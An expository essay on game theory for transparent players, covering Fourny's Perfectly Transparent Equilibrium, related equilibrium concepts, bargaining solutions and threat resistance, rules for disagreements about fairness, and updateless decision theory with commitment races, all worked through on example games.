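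The procedure rejects (9, 7) because Column could supposedly have got 8 by choosing Centre. This assumes that Row would have answered with Middle, although Bottom would have given Row 8 instead of 6. Fourny rules out Bottom as the answer to Centre because it would leave Column with only 3, when Column could have guaranteed itself 4. A rational Column that foresaw this outcome would therefore not have chosen Centre. Row could reasonably reply that this is a reason for Column to avoid Centre, not for Row to give up its best move.

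The answer also depends on the outcome at Bottom and Left, which is worse for both players than (9, 7). Suppose we lower Column's payoff there from 6 to 3.5. The first round then removes that outcome, so Bottom guarantees Row 9 in the second round. The thresholds become (9, 8), and no outcome survives. Column therefore gets its favourite outcome in the original game only because it might have answered Bottom with Left.

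Fourny suggests that players stuck in a bad Nash equilibrium could sign a contract to act as if his assumptions held. In his first 3-by-3 game, both would gain by signing. In this one, Row would get 7 instead of 9, so Row would have no reason to sign. Fourny acknowledges that his equilibrium is not always better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium.

### Two relatives that select less

Two other proposals also drop the assumption that players choose independently. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium assigns a probability to each combination of moves, so the players' moves can be correlated. We calculate the expected payoff of each move given that the player makes it, and every move with positive probability must have the highest expected payoff of that player's moves. If a move has probability 0, we calculate its expected payoff by giving it a tiny probability and letting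 that shrink to 0.

Mutual cooperation qualifies in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose both players nearly always cooperate, but when one defects, the other nearly always defects too. Each then expects about 2 from cooperating and about 0 from defecting. But mutual defection also qualifies if, when one player cooperates, the other nearly always defects.

In the unequal meeting game, meeting at A and meeting at B both qualify. The outcome (0, 0), where each player goes alone to their own favourite place, also qualifies if we suppose that a player who went to the other place would probably miss the other player there too. Tossing a shared fair coin would be a natural compromise, but it does not qualify. Row would expect 4 when going to A and only 1 when going to B, so going to B would not have the highest expected payoff. Spohn's definition therefore selects no single outcome in either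 test game.

Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass study "translucent" players, whose opponents may learn of a change of plan and respond to it. As Fourny describes their proposal, each player is rational and believes that the others would still have been rational if that player had acted differently. Fourny also requires that the player would still have been rational in that case.

With the weaker assumption, a player can reject a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move. We remove all such moves and repeat. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games (2017)* shows that in a symmetric game, the move chosen by Hofstadter's rule always survives this process.

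In the two test games, the process removes nothing. For example, Row can't reject cooperating in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperating might bring 2 and defecting might bring 0. The process does sometimes select a single outcome in an unequal game. In Fourny's second 3-by-3 game, it removes Top, then Left, then Middle, then Centre, leaving (9, 7). Row gets its best move there because the process includes no assumption that Row would give it up to protect Column.

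Such conflicts seem rare in random games. In a sample of about 12 million 3-by-3 games, Fourny found just over 8,000 whose Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium did not survive Halpern and Pass's process.

Valerio Capraro and Halpern later defined translucent equilibrium. When players have only two moves each and don't randomise, it is the same as the first round of Fourny's procedure. It therefore allows both (2, 2) and (0, 0) in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, and every outcome except (-1, -1) in the meeting game.

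### Can predictions be correct in every possible world?

Fourny argues that if a certain outcome were the result, Row would have known it and chosen something else. The main objection in the online discussion came from the commenter Vladimir Nesov, who said that Row's belief can't be knowledge, because Row's reaction to it makes it false.

Ghislain Fourny replied that the statement is counterfactual. In the standard account by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if P were true, Q would be true" holds when Q is true in the closest possible world where P is true, even if P is false in the actual world. Nesov answered that he had instead meant that the belief is false in the same world where Row holds it. He also asked what the possible worlds are here and what makes one closer than another.

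Fourny (2018) partly answers this with a formal model in *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium*. Each world in the model contains a complete combination of moves, and a separate function specifies which world is closest if a player chooses differently. This function is an extra assumption, which we can't derive from what the players know.

The model handles self-defeating predictions by allowing logically impossible worlds. It also weakens the players' grasp of logic as they consider what they would have done if they had already done something else. After enough such steps, they regard everything as possible and nothing as necessary. At that level, they can rule out only outcomes below their security levels, which gives the first round of elimination. Each higher level adds another round.

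Fourny says this weakening is needed to let players know one another's strategies in every possible world. He conjectures that such knowledge, complete logical ability and rationality cannot all hold in every world. The model makes his assumptions precise, but it is hard to see why a player who had chosen differently would also have been worse at logic.

Fourny calls the assumption of such complete knowledge "outrageously unrealistic". He argues, following Dupuy, that the players need only believe they predict one another perfectly. That works if everyone shares the belief. But in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who holds it against an unconditional defector will cooperate and get -1, when defecting would have guaranteed 0. A transparent player can read the defector's program and see that the belief is false, and the theory does not cover what to do then.

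Another commenter thought the approach was all or nothing, because people get closer to ideal Nash play as they get smarter, but no closer to the perfect knowledge of an opponent that Fourny requires. The commenter said AI systems that can read each other's source code might be an exception.

Imperfect prediction can still support cooperation, though. Suppose each player thinks that, whatever they choose, the other's choice will match it with probability r. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row expects 3r − 1 from cooperating and 6 − 6r from defecting, so cooperating is better when r is above 7/9. For Column, r need only be above 2/3. This calculation is not part of Fourny's theory, because it uses the sizes of the payoffs.

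Letting players read each other's source code is not enough by itself to satisfy Fourny's assumptions either. In a program equilibrium, a player who considers switching programs treats the other player's program as fixed, whereas a player in Fourny's model assumes that the other would have foreseen the switch. Fourny leaves open how to change program equilibrium to match his assumptions.

### Games played in turn and later work

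The idea began with games in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy, 2014) defines a solution for such games when no player is indifferent between outcomes. The solution is unique and efficient, as in the later version, but here it always exists.

In the earlier game, one player may send $3 to a second, who receives double and may return $4. In ordinary analysis, the second player would keep everything, so the first player doesn't send the money. Under perfect prediction, the second player can't keep all $6, because the first player would have foreseen this and kept the $3. The second player receives the money only if they will return $4. The first player therefore ends up with $4 and the second with $2, instead of $3 and nothing.

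If the players of the unequal meeting game move in turn instead of at the same time, the same reasoning selects the first player's favourite place. Elimination by Row's guarantees leaves only (4, 1) when Row goes first, and the same process leaves only (1, 2) when Column does. This works because the order of moves distinguishes the players, which their rankings alone do not.

Fourny later extended the approach to players at different points in space and time, where some have seen the others' moves and some have not. In *Nashian game theory is incompatible with quantum physics* (2021), he and Michal Baczyk apply it to experiments in quantum physics. They question the assumption that physicists choose what to measure independently of everything those choices could not have caused. This assumption resembles the one that players choose independently. *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality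 scenarios* (2024) continues this work and still favours a weaker idea of free choice, in which a person could have acted otherwise, but others would then have predicted that other action.

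## Bargaining solutions as the target

Fourny's procedure gives no answer in the unequal meeting game because it uses only the players' rankings of the outcomes. Bargaining theory also uses the sizes of their gains and the payoffs they get if they fail to agree. Perhaps transparent players should reach the outcome that a bargaining theory selects. Programs that read each other could enforce it, since they can sustain any split that gives each player at least their security level.

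The economist Binmore takes the same step for human societies, as Skyrms (2022) explains in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*. The folk theorem for repeated games leaves infinitely many efficient equilibria. Binmore treats the choice among them as a bargaining problem and morality as a way to solve it.

### Gauthier's proposal

The philosopher David Gauthier made an early proposal of this kind in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He combines an account of which disposition a rational person should have with a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation.

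A "straightforward maximiser" always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. Gauthier assumes that people can judge one another's dispositions better than chance, but not with certainty.

Suppose half the population are constrained maximisers and half are straightforward maximisers, and everyone plays the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma with a random partner. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, with probability q it mistakes its partner for a constrained maximiser and cooperates while the partner defects. In all other cases both defect. Constrained maximisers average 1 + p/2 − q/2 and straightforward maximisers average 1 + q, so constrained maximisers do better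 if p is more than three times q. Between fully transparent players q is 0, so constrained maximisers do better whenever p is above 0.

Under Gauthier's rule for the terms of cooperation, each player claims the most they could get without making the other worse off than with no agreement. A player's relative concession is the fraction of their claimed gain over no agreement that they give up. The players choose the outcome that makes the larger of the two relative concessions as small as possible. Constrained maximisers refuse to cooperate on terms that fall well short of this outcome.

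*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies bargaining theory to agents in causally disconnected parts of a large universe. The agents are similar enough that each one's decision is evidence about the others'. They can all gain by cooperating, but their values differ, so they have to choose a compromise.

### Three solutions and their axioms

A bargaining problem consists of the payoffs that the players can reach together and a disagreement point, (d₁, d₂), which they get if they fail to agree. Most of the literature focuses on three solutions. In the table, u₁ and u₂ are the players' payoffs, and m₁ and m₂ are the most that each could get while the other gets at least their disagreement payoff.

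| Solution | What it selects |
|---|---|
| Nash (1950) | The outcome with the largest product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky (1975) | The efficient outcome where (u₁ − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂) |
| Egalitarian (Kalai, 1977) | The outcome with the largest smaller gain, usually where u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂ |

With two players, Gauthier's rule gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, because equal fractions gained mean equal fractions conceded.

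All three solutions are efficient, at least in the sense that no other outcome is better for both players. All three also treat the players alike when the bargaining problem is symmetric. They differ over three further axioms:

- Scale invariance: changing the units of a player's utility does not change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing outcomes that the players would not have chosen does not change the outcome, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.
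- Monotonicity: if Column can now get at least as much as before alongside every payoff that Row might get, and Row's best possible payoff is unchanged, Column does not end up with less.

Nash's solution satisfies scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies scale invariance and monotonicity, and the egalitarian solution satisfies independence and monotonicity. No efficient and symmetric solution can satisfy all three, because Nash proved that his is the only such solution with scale invariance and independence, and it is not monotonic.

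### The unequal Prisoner's Dilemma

If mutual defection, (0, 0), is the disagreement point and the players can randomize with a shared coin, the relevant efficient outcomes lie on the line from (2, 2) towards (6, -1), where Column's payoff is 7/2 − (3/4)u₁. The players reach these outcomes by both cooperating most of the time and letting Row defect alone the rest.

| Solution | Payoffs (Row, Column) | How often Row defects alone |
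|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 2, 2 | Never |
| Nash | 7/3, 7/4 | 1/12 of the time |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 98/37, 56/37 | 6/37 of the time |
| Largest total that respects the security levels | 14/3, 0 | 2/3 of the time |

The Nash solution maximises the product u₁(7/2 − (3/4)u₁), which gives u₁ = 7/3. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each player the same fraction of their best possible payoff, which is 14/3 for Row and 8/3 for Column. That fraction is 21/37, or about 57%. The last row shows the earlier result of maximising the total, for comparison.

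If we now double Column's payoffs, the egalitarian solution moves to (2.8, 1.4) in the original units, because it equates Row's payoff with twice Column's. Nash's solution doesn't move, because the product of the two players' payoffs doubles at every outcome. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution doesn't move either, because Column's best payoff doubles along with the rest. The egalitarian solution therefore needs a way to compare the players' units.

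Here is how Nash's axioms lead to (7/3, 7/4):

1. Divide Row's payoffs by 7/3 and Column's by 7/4. By scale invariance, this changes nothing of substance.
2. The line through (2, 2) and (6, -1) becomes the line where the two payoffs total 2. Every feasible outcome lies on or below it.
3. Imagine a larger problem where the players can reach any pair of payoffs from 0 upwards with a total of at most 2. This problem is symmetric, so by symmetry and efficiency its solution is (1, 1).
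4. Remove the outcomes that the real game does not offer. The outcome (1, 1) is still available, so by independence it remains the solution.
5. Change back to the original units, where (1, 1) is (7/3, 7/4).

This argument depends heavily on independence, the axiom that people most often reject. Suppose Column could no longer defect on a cooperator, so that (-1, 3) drops out of the game. No solution in the table uses that outcome. Nash's solution is unchanged, but Column's payoff under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution falls from about 1.51 to 1.27, because the most that Column can claim has dropped from 8/3 to 2. Someone who thinks of unused options as bargaining chips will find this drop natural. The case for independence is that the solution shouldn't depend on which unused options we happened to list when we described the game.

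The usual objection to Nash's solution is that it lacks monotonicity, a criticism Kalai and Kalai (2011) attribute to Kalai and Smorodinsky. Suppose two players who get nothing without an agreement can reach (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery over these. Nash's solution is (75, 75). If (100, 70) replaces (75, 75), the most the second player can get rises for every positive payoff to the first. Yet Nash's solution becomes (100, 70), which gives the second player 5 less than before. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (75, 75) to about (76.9, 76.9).

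People can agree on these calculations and still disagree about which outcome is right, because they accept different axioms. More than three positions are possible. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) relaxes the independence axiom and obtains a class of solutions, with Nash's as an extreme case.

Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, suggests choosing a bargaining solution by asking which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can deviate from it at a cost. Depending on the technology, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of money or another outcome. This replaces a dispute about axioms with a question of fact, but two transparent players who meet only once may not belong to a society with any such norm.

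Even efficiency, which all three solutions assume, does not follow from rationality alone. In Gavan's (2025) *Negotiated Binding Agreements*, each player proposes their own action in each round, and the proposals become binding once both players repeat them. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, this process can end in mutual defection, because if each player expects the other to propose only defection, neither gains by proposing anything else. Rational players may therefore fail to reach the outcome that a bargaining solution selects.

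### What happens if they fail to agree?

Mutual defection is a natural disagreement point in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it is what players would do without an agreement. The unequal meeting game has no such obvious fallback. One candidate is (0, 0), where each player stubbornly goes to their own favourite place. Another is (2/3, 1/2), the security levels with random strategies. The choice affects every solution:

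| Solution | From (0, 0) | From (2/3, 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | 3.5, 7/6 | 37/12, 47/36 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 2.8, 1.4 | about 2.72, 1.43 |
| Egalitarian | 1.75, 1.75 | about 1.88, 1.71 |

Under Nash's solution, the players meet at A about 83% of the time if their fallback is (0, 0), but only about 69% of the time if it is their security levels. Row therefore prefers (0, 0) as the fallback, even though it is worse for both players than their security levels.

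Nash's solution rewards a player who would lose less than the other if bargaining failed. On the line between the two meeting places, Row's final payoff is 3.5 + d₁/2 − (3/2)d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are Row's and Column's disagreement payoffs. Lowering Column's disagreement payoff by one unit therefore increases Row's final payoff three times as much as raising Row's own disagreement payoff by one unit.

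Normally a player could dismiss some threats as bluffs. For example, once bargaining has failed, Row would rather join Column at B and get 1 than stand alone at A. But a transparent player can commit to such a threat in its program, where the other player can read it. Row could also commit to a worse threat, such as using a device that lowers Column's payoff by 1/3 if they fail to agree, without affecting Row's. The disagreement point would then be (0, -1/3), and Nash's solution would be (4, 1). Row would always get its favourite place, and since the players would agree, it would never have to use the device.

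Gauthier rules this out by excluding from the starting point any advantage that a player gained by making the other worse off than they would have been in that player's absence. This is a moral constraint on the game, however, and applying it still requires working out how each player would have fared without the other.

### Three ways to handle threats

In 1953, Nash made threats part of the game. In his variable-threat model, each player first commits to a strategy that they will carry out if bargaining fails. The payoffs from these two strategies become the disagreement point for Nash's bargaining solution, so each player chooses a threat for its effect on the final bargain.

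In both test games, the best threats lead to (0, 0). Both players threaten to defect in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, and each threatens to go to their own favourite place in the meeting game. The solutions are therefore (7/3, 7/4) and (3.5, 7/6), as before. Using the best threats to set the disagreement point removes an arbitrary choice, but it rewards any player who acquires a better way to hurt the other.

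The coco value, short for cooperation and competition, has the same feature. Kalai and Kalai developed it for games where players can pay each other and value money equally and linearly, so money provides the common unit that utilities lack. The method splits a two-player game into two simpler games with the same moves. In the cooperative game, both players get the average of their original payoffs, (u₁ + u₂)/2. In the competitive game, Row gets (u₁ − u₂)/2 and Column gets the negative of that. A player's coco value is the highest payoff in the cooperative game plus that player's payoff when both play the competitive game optimally.

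If we treat the payoffs in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma as money, the players' average payoff is largest when only Row defects, at 2.5. In the competitive game both players defect and get 0. The coco value is therefore (2.5, 2.5), which the players reach when Row alone defects, gets 6 and pays Column 3.5. The coco value of the meeting game is also (2.5, 2.5), which the players reach when they meet at A and Row pays Column 1.5.

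In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the forum writer Diffractor objects to the coco value's competitive game. If one player gains a costless way to do something the other would pay $1,000 to avoid, the coco value gives the first player $500 for not doing it. A decision theory that aimed for the coco value would therefore encourage everyone to invent worse threats.

Diffractor traces the problem to an axiom behind the coco value: gaining an extra action never lowers a player's payoff. The game of chicken shows why one might reject this axiom. A sensible opponent swerves for a driver whose car never had a steering wheel. Adding a wheel gives the driver more options, but the opponent can then reasonably ask them to swerve half the time.

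Diffractor first suggests replacing the fallback with a correlated equilibrium, so that neither player would want to abandon it if negotiations failed. The players then choose the outcome with the largest total and use payments to split the gain over the fallback equally. This works in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium. But the meeting game has many correlated equilibria, including both meetings. If the fallback is A, the total is already as large as possible, so the result is (4, 1). If the fallback is B, moving to A raises the total from 3 to 5, and splitting the gain gives (2, 3). The players would therefore disagree about the fallback instead. Diffractor acknowledges the general problem that there are many correlated equilibria and no principled way to pick one.

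A commenter on the post proposed using whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but noted that if the players always agree, nobody finds out what that would have been.

Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It also starts with games where players can pay each other. With two players, it works as follows:

1. Toss a fair coin to decide who has the initiative.
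2. The player with the initiative commits to an action. The other would ordinarily give the selfish best response, so the first player pays them just enough to choose the response with the largest total instead. The first player claims what is left of that total.
3. The other player accepts this claim but proposes the best total in the whole game, and keeps everything above the claim.
4. Each player's ROSE value is their average over the two results of the toss.

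In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row would defect if it had the initiative. The total would then be 5 if Column cooperated, and Column could get 0 by defecting, so Row claims 5 and leaves Column 0. Column would also defect if it had the initiative. The total would then be 2 if Row cooperated, and Row could get 0 by defecting, so Column claims 2. The best total in the game is 5, so Column's claim leaves Row 3. Averaging the two divisions, (5, 0) and (3, 2), gives (4, 1). The same steps give (3.5, 1.5) in the meeting game.

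Suppose Row now gets a button that, when pressed, lowers Column's payoff by 2 whatever else happens and doesn't affect Row's. The coco value of the Prisoner's Dilemma changes from (2.5, 2.5) to (3.5, 1.5). The ROSE value doesn't change, because pressing the button lowers the total and Column's selfish payoff by the same amount, so Row can't claim a larger payoff.

Players can still gain from conditional threats. Suppose Row can defect in a way that lowers Column's payoff by 100, but only if Column defects too. Column's best selfish response is now to cooperate and get -1, so Row can claim 6 instead of 5 when it has the initiative. The ROSE value becomes (4.5, 0.5) and the coco value (6, -1). A harsher penalty would not increase Row's payoff further under either. Diffractor therefore describes the ROSE value as resistant to threats, but not immune to them.

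Another version, for bargaining without money, uses the slope of the efficient line as an exchange rate between the players' utilities. A solution is an outcome where both players fall short of their best possible payoffs by the same amount at that rate. For the meeting game this is (2.5, 1.5), provided that both players' payoffs get some weight. Row falls short of 4 by 1.5 and Column falls short of 2 by 0.5, and these shortfalls are equal because three units of Row's utility trade for one of Column's along the line. A fair coin flip between A and B gives these expected payoffs, and the solution is a fair coin flip whatever units each player's utility is measured in.

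It is also the same from either disagreement point. In this version, a disagreement point matters only if it limits how much a player can demand, and under both candidates Row can still demand 4 and Column 2. Row gains nothing from the device that takes 1/3 from Column.

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, the disagreement point does limit Row's demand, because Column would reject any payoff below 0. The solution is (26/9, 4/3), or about (2.89, 1.33). If Row could impose a penalty of 1 on Column for failing to agree, Row's largest demand would rise from 14/3 to 6, and the solution would move to about (3.56, 0.83). Larger penalties would have no further effect.

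ROSE comes closest to what one would want between players who can build threats, but it has two gaps. Diffractor's proof that it is the only solution with certain natural properties covers only games in which one player's sole action is to pay the other. And some games without money have several ROSE outcomes, so the players may again have to choose between outcomes.

### Players who disagree about fairness

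These solutions help only if both players use the same one, and the players have reasons to choose different ones. In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row does better under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution than under the Nash or egalitarian solutions, while Column does best under the egalitarian one. Nalebuff (2019) describes a real negotiation over how to divide a $5 million saving, in which his side faced a partner 2,000 times its size. He notes that when two ways of looking at a division give different outcomes, each side picks the one that favours it.

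In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes that a player may accept less than it thinks fair, but only if the other player also gets less than the fair outcome would have given them. This is a compromise between refusing every deal the player thinks unfair, which would often leave both players with nothing, and accepting every deal that is better than no deal, which would let the other player exploit it.

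His example is a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma that two transparent players repeat four times. Constant cooperation gives (12, 12) and constant defection gives (8, 8). Suppose the second player is programmed to insist on defecting once while the first always cooperates, for payoffs of (9, 14). The first player should refuse, because a player known to accept would receive only such offers. But it can accept (10, 11), because the second player then gets less than the 12 it would have had from the fair outcome and so gains nothing by insisting.

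Yudkowsky later gave a version for offers that a player can only accept or reject. Suppose two players have 10 to divide, the responder thinks 5 each is fair, and the proposer demands 6. The responder accepts with probability just under 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the 5 it would get by demanding 5. For any demand d above 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/d.

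This policy also lowers the responder's expected payoff. After a demand for 6, the responder expects about 3.33 instead of the 4 on offer, and the players together lose a sixth of the total on average. After a demand for 8, the responder expects 1.25 instead of 2, and the players lose three eighths of the total. These losses are the same even if the proposer believes the larger share is fair.

Suppose that in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row believes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Column believes in the egalitarian one. Row proposes payoffs of (98/37, 56/37), but Column thinks Row deserves only 2. Column therefore accepts with probability just under 37/49, or about 76%, so that Row expects slightly less than 2. Otherwise they both defect. Column expects about 1.14. Always accepting would give Column 1.51, but then every Row would have reason to make the same demand.

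Stuart Armstrong, in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, suggested a less wasteful rule in which each player gets what the other considers fair for them. In this example, Row gets Column's figure of 2 and Column gets Row's figure of 56/37, or about 1.51. Nobody gains by inflating their own fair share, because a player's notion of fairness affects only what the other gets.

But for the same reason, nobody loses anything by being stingy. Another commenter pointed out that a player who slightly prefers to see the other do badly could lower the other's payoff without reducing their own, or threaten to. Yudkowsky's rule penalizes such behaviour, even if only slightly. How large the penalty should be probably depends on how often a player expects to meet exploiters rather than people who honestly disagree.

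Neither rule defines what is fair. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and asks what to do with it. *Cooperative Oracles*, a post that formalises his idea, likewise takes as given a "fair set" for each player, containing the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited. The rules protect a player who has a standard of fairness and give players a reason to adopt standards that others share.

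One could instead look for a procedure that makes the standards converge. Nalebuff mentions a 1986 result by Eric van Damme in which each player names a bargaining solution and claims the payoff it gives them. If the claims are incompatible, the players rule out every outcome that gives anyone more than they claimed, then apply their solutions again to the remaining outcomes.

Suppose that in the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, Row names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Column names the Nash solution. Row's claim falls from 2.65 to 2.48, 2.40, and 2.37, approaching 7/3. Column's claim stays at 7/4 because of the independence axiom. The players end up at the Nash solution, so Row gains nothing by naming a different one.

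This seems to favour the Nash solution, though the egalitarian solution also satisfies independence. If Column names the egalitarian solution and Row names the Nash solution, Column keeps claiming 2, Row keeps claiming 7/3, and they never agree. The procedure works only if the players already accept limits on which solutions they may name.

A simpler approach is for players to randomise over their favourite bargaining solutions. In *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Conley and Chakravorti (2004) consider players who do this when bargaining over the many efficient equilibria of an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Randomising is normally inefficient, because the average of two efficient outcomes can be inefficient. However, Conley and Chakravorti show that randomising between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions is efficient in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

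When mutual cooperation is efficient, the efficient outcomes form two straight segments that meet at mutual cooperation. Mixing the two solutions is wasteful only if they lie on different segments, which never happens. If mutual cooperation gives Row less than half of Row's best possible gain, both solutions lie on the segment that favours Row. If it gives Column less than half of Column's best possible gain, both lie on the other segment. If it gives each player at least half, Nash's solution is mutual cooperation itself, which belongs to both segments and so shares one with the other solution.

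In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives Row 3/7 of its best gain, so both solutions give Row more than mutual cooperation does. A fair coin between them gives about (2.49, 1.63), which is efficient. If Column insisted on its own best outcome, (0, 8/3), a fair coin between that and Nash's solution would give about (1.17, 2.21). This is inefficient, because the players could raise Column's payoff to 2.28 without lowering Row's.

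In the meeting game, all the efficient outcomes lie on a single line, so randomising between any two of them is also efficient. The players still have to agree to randomise and agree on the odds.

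## Choosing the best policy before the others do

Bargaining works only if both players accept the same solution. A player who commits to a policy before the other has decided doesn't need this agreement, because the other then has to adapt. This suggests another desideratum, that a decision theory should pick the policy with the highest expected payoff, given how the others will respond to it. Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) try to do this, and when there is only one player, it is clear what they should aim for.

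### One player with several decisions

In ordinary decision theory, a player updates on what it has observed and then chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* points out that, strictly speaking, this procedure fits only a game in which one player acts once. It can go wrong even if the player acts just twice.

Suppose a driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. Taking the first exit is worth 0 to him, taking the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. He can't plan to take only the second exit, because he can't tell which one it is. If he doesn't randomise, he can either always drive on, which is worth 1, or always exit, which is worth 0.

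So he sets out planning to drive on. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so he expects to get 2 on average by exiting. If he acts on this, he will always leave at the first exit and get 0. A follower of UDT avoids this mistake by comparing whole policies. If it can randomise, driving on with probability p at each exit is worth 4p(1 − p) + p² on average, which is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3.

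The forum post *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (cousin_it, 2014) uses games of this kind as a simple model of UDT. Each game is a tree of moves by one player and by chance, and the player may be unable to tell some points in the tree apart. A policy gives a move, or probabilities over moves, for each situation the player can distinguish. In a finite game, some policy always has the highest average payoff. Aiming for the highest average payoff also works for several players with identical payoffs, as long as they break ties in the same way.

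### Row first, Column first, or both

Suppose that in the unequal meeting game, Row binds itself to A and Column learns this before choosing. Column gets 1 by going to A and 0 by going to B, so the result is (4, 1). If Column binds itself to B first and Row learns this, Row gets 1 by going to B and 0 by going to A, so the result is (1, 2). If Row binds itself to A and Column binds itself to B before either learns what the other has done, the result is (0, 0).

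A player chooses first if the other player's choice depends on theirs, regardless of which choice happens earlier in time. Transparent players therefore compete over whose program treats the other's as fixed and responds to it.

In the unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain a lot by committing to a way of responding to the other player. Committing to a single move gains nothing, because the other player will defect regardless. Row can commit to cooperating slightly more than a third as often as Column, which leads to payoffs close to (14/3, 0). Column can commit to cooperating with probability slightly above 1/3 if Row's program always cooperates, and to defecting otherwise. Row then does best by always cooperating, and the payoffs are close to (0, 8/3). If both players make these commitments, both defect and get 0.

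The desideratum therefore gives a different outcome depending on who goes first, and it doesn't determine who that is. One could treat the decision to bind oneself as a game too. Suppose that two players of the meeting game who both wait will toss a fair coin to choose the place:

| | Column binds itself to B | Column waits |
|---|---|---|
| Row binds itself to A | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Row waits | 1, 2 | 2.5, 1.5 |

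Row does better by binding itself if it thinks the probability that Column will do so is below 3/5, and Column does better by binding itself if it thinks the probability for Row is below 1/3. If Row's estimate is 1/2 and Column's is 1/4, both bind themselves and each gets 0, even though each chose the best policy given its beliefs.

Correct beliefs don't guarantee a good result either. In one equilibrium of this game, Row binds itself with probability 1/3 and Column with probability 3/5. They clash one time in five, and their average payoffs are 1.6 and about 1.33. Both would do better with the coin. In each of the other two equilibria, one player binds itself and the other waits, which leaves them with the original disagreement about A and B.

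### Deciding first means knowing less

Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that this is a fault in the idea of UDT, not just a missing detail. An updateless player has an advantage over players who update on everything they learn, because in games like chicken it can bully them or commit to ignoring bullies, and they adapt. Two updateless players can't both have this advantage over each other.

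An updateless player chooses its policy before taking in any information, including information about the other player. Demski compares this to people trying to coordinate by writing down their decisions at the same time without looking at one another's. Players who follow other theories may also have to choose simultaneously, but they can use past experience to guess what the others will do.

Strictly speaking, an updateless player wants the option of moving first, because it can then still choose to wait. But if it waits, the other player may commit first. Each player therefore has a reason to settle its policy earlier, when it knows less.

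The decision also becomes harder. If the players don't randomise, the meeting game has two moves, four rules for responding to the other player's move, and 256 rules for choosing one of those four in response to the other player's rule. A player who wants to influence how the other chooses a policy has to search these larger sets in less time, and find a rule simple enough for the other player to predict. Demski thinks people who try to choose policies early face the same coordination problem as people who try to choose actions late, but with "more options and less time to think".

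A player can't avoid the problem by thinking longer without observing anything, because thinking is also a way of learning. If Row works out from Column's code that Column will certainly go to B, Row's best move is to follow, just as if Row had watched Column go there. To avoid giving in, Row must choose its policy before doing the calculation, when its beliefs about the result may be poor. Logical induction, the best theory of such beliefs that Demski knew of, guarantees almost nothing about their quality early on.

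An exchange in the comments on Demski's post shows that better prediction can even be a disadvantage. One participant defended a version of UDT that chooses the action with the highest payoff it can prove. Another asked how a human should play chicken against such a program if it had vastly more computing power and could simulate the human. The human should drive straight, because the program will foresee this and swerve. The first participant accepted that the program would swerve.

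### From the handshake to equilibrium selection

UDT researchers had hoped that two agents using UDT would recognise each other's reasoning and cooperate, much as two FairBots do by Löb's theorem. Demski calls this a handshake. He argues that explaining it amounts to explaining why players reach a good equilibrium instead of a bad one.

He starts from the fact that two players who rely on predicting each other must somehow learn how the other behaves. In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. But repetition brings back the folk theorem's very many equilibria, some of which are bad for everyone.

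Even programs that search for proofs fit this description. We can calculate what they do by imagining a series of rounds in which a statement counts as provable if it was true in every earlier round. Everything counts as provable in the first round, because there are no earlier ones. FairBot therefore cooperates in the first round, and in each later round it cooperates only if its opponent has always cooperated so far. This strategy is known in repeated games as Grim Trigger. Against an unconditional defector, FairBot cooperates once and then defects in every later round. Its actual move is the one it settles on, which here is to defect.

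The same calculation explains why two programs that cooperate unless they can prove the other defects end up defecting. In the opening round, each program's defection counts as provable, so both defect, and they keep defecting in every later round. The starting assumption about what is provable therefore determines which equilibrium they reach.

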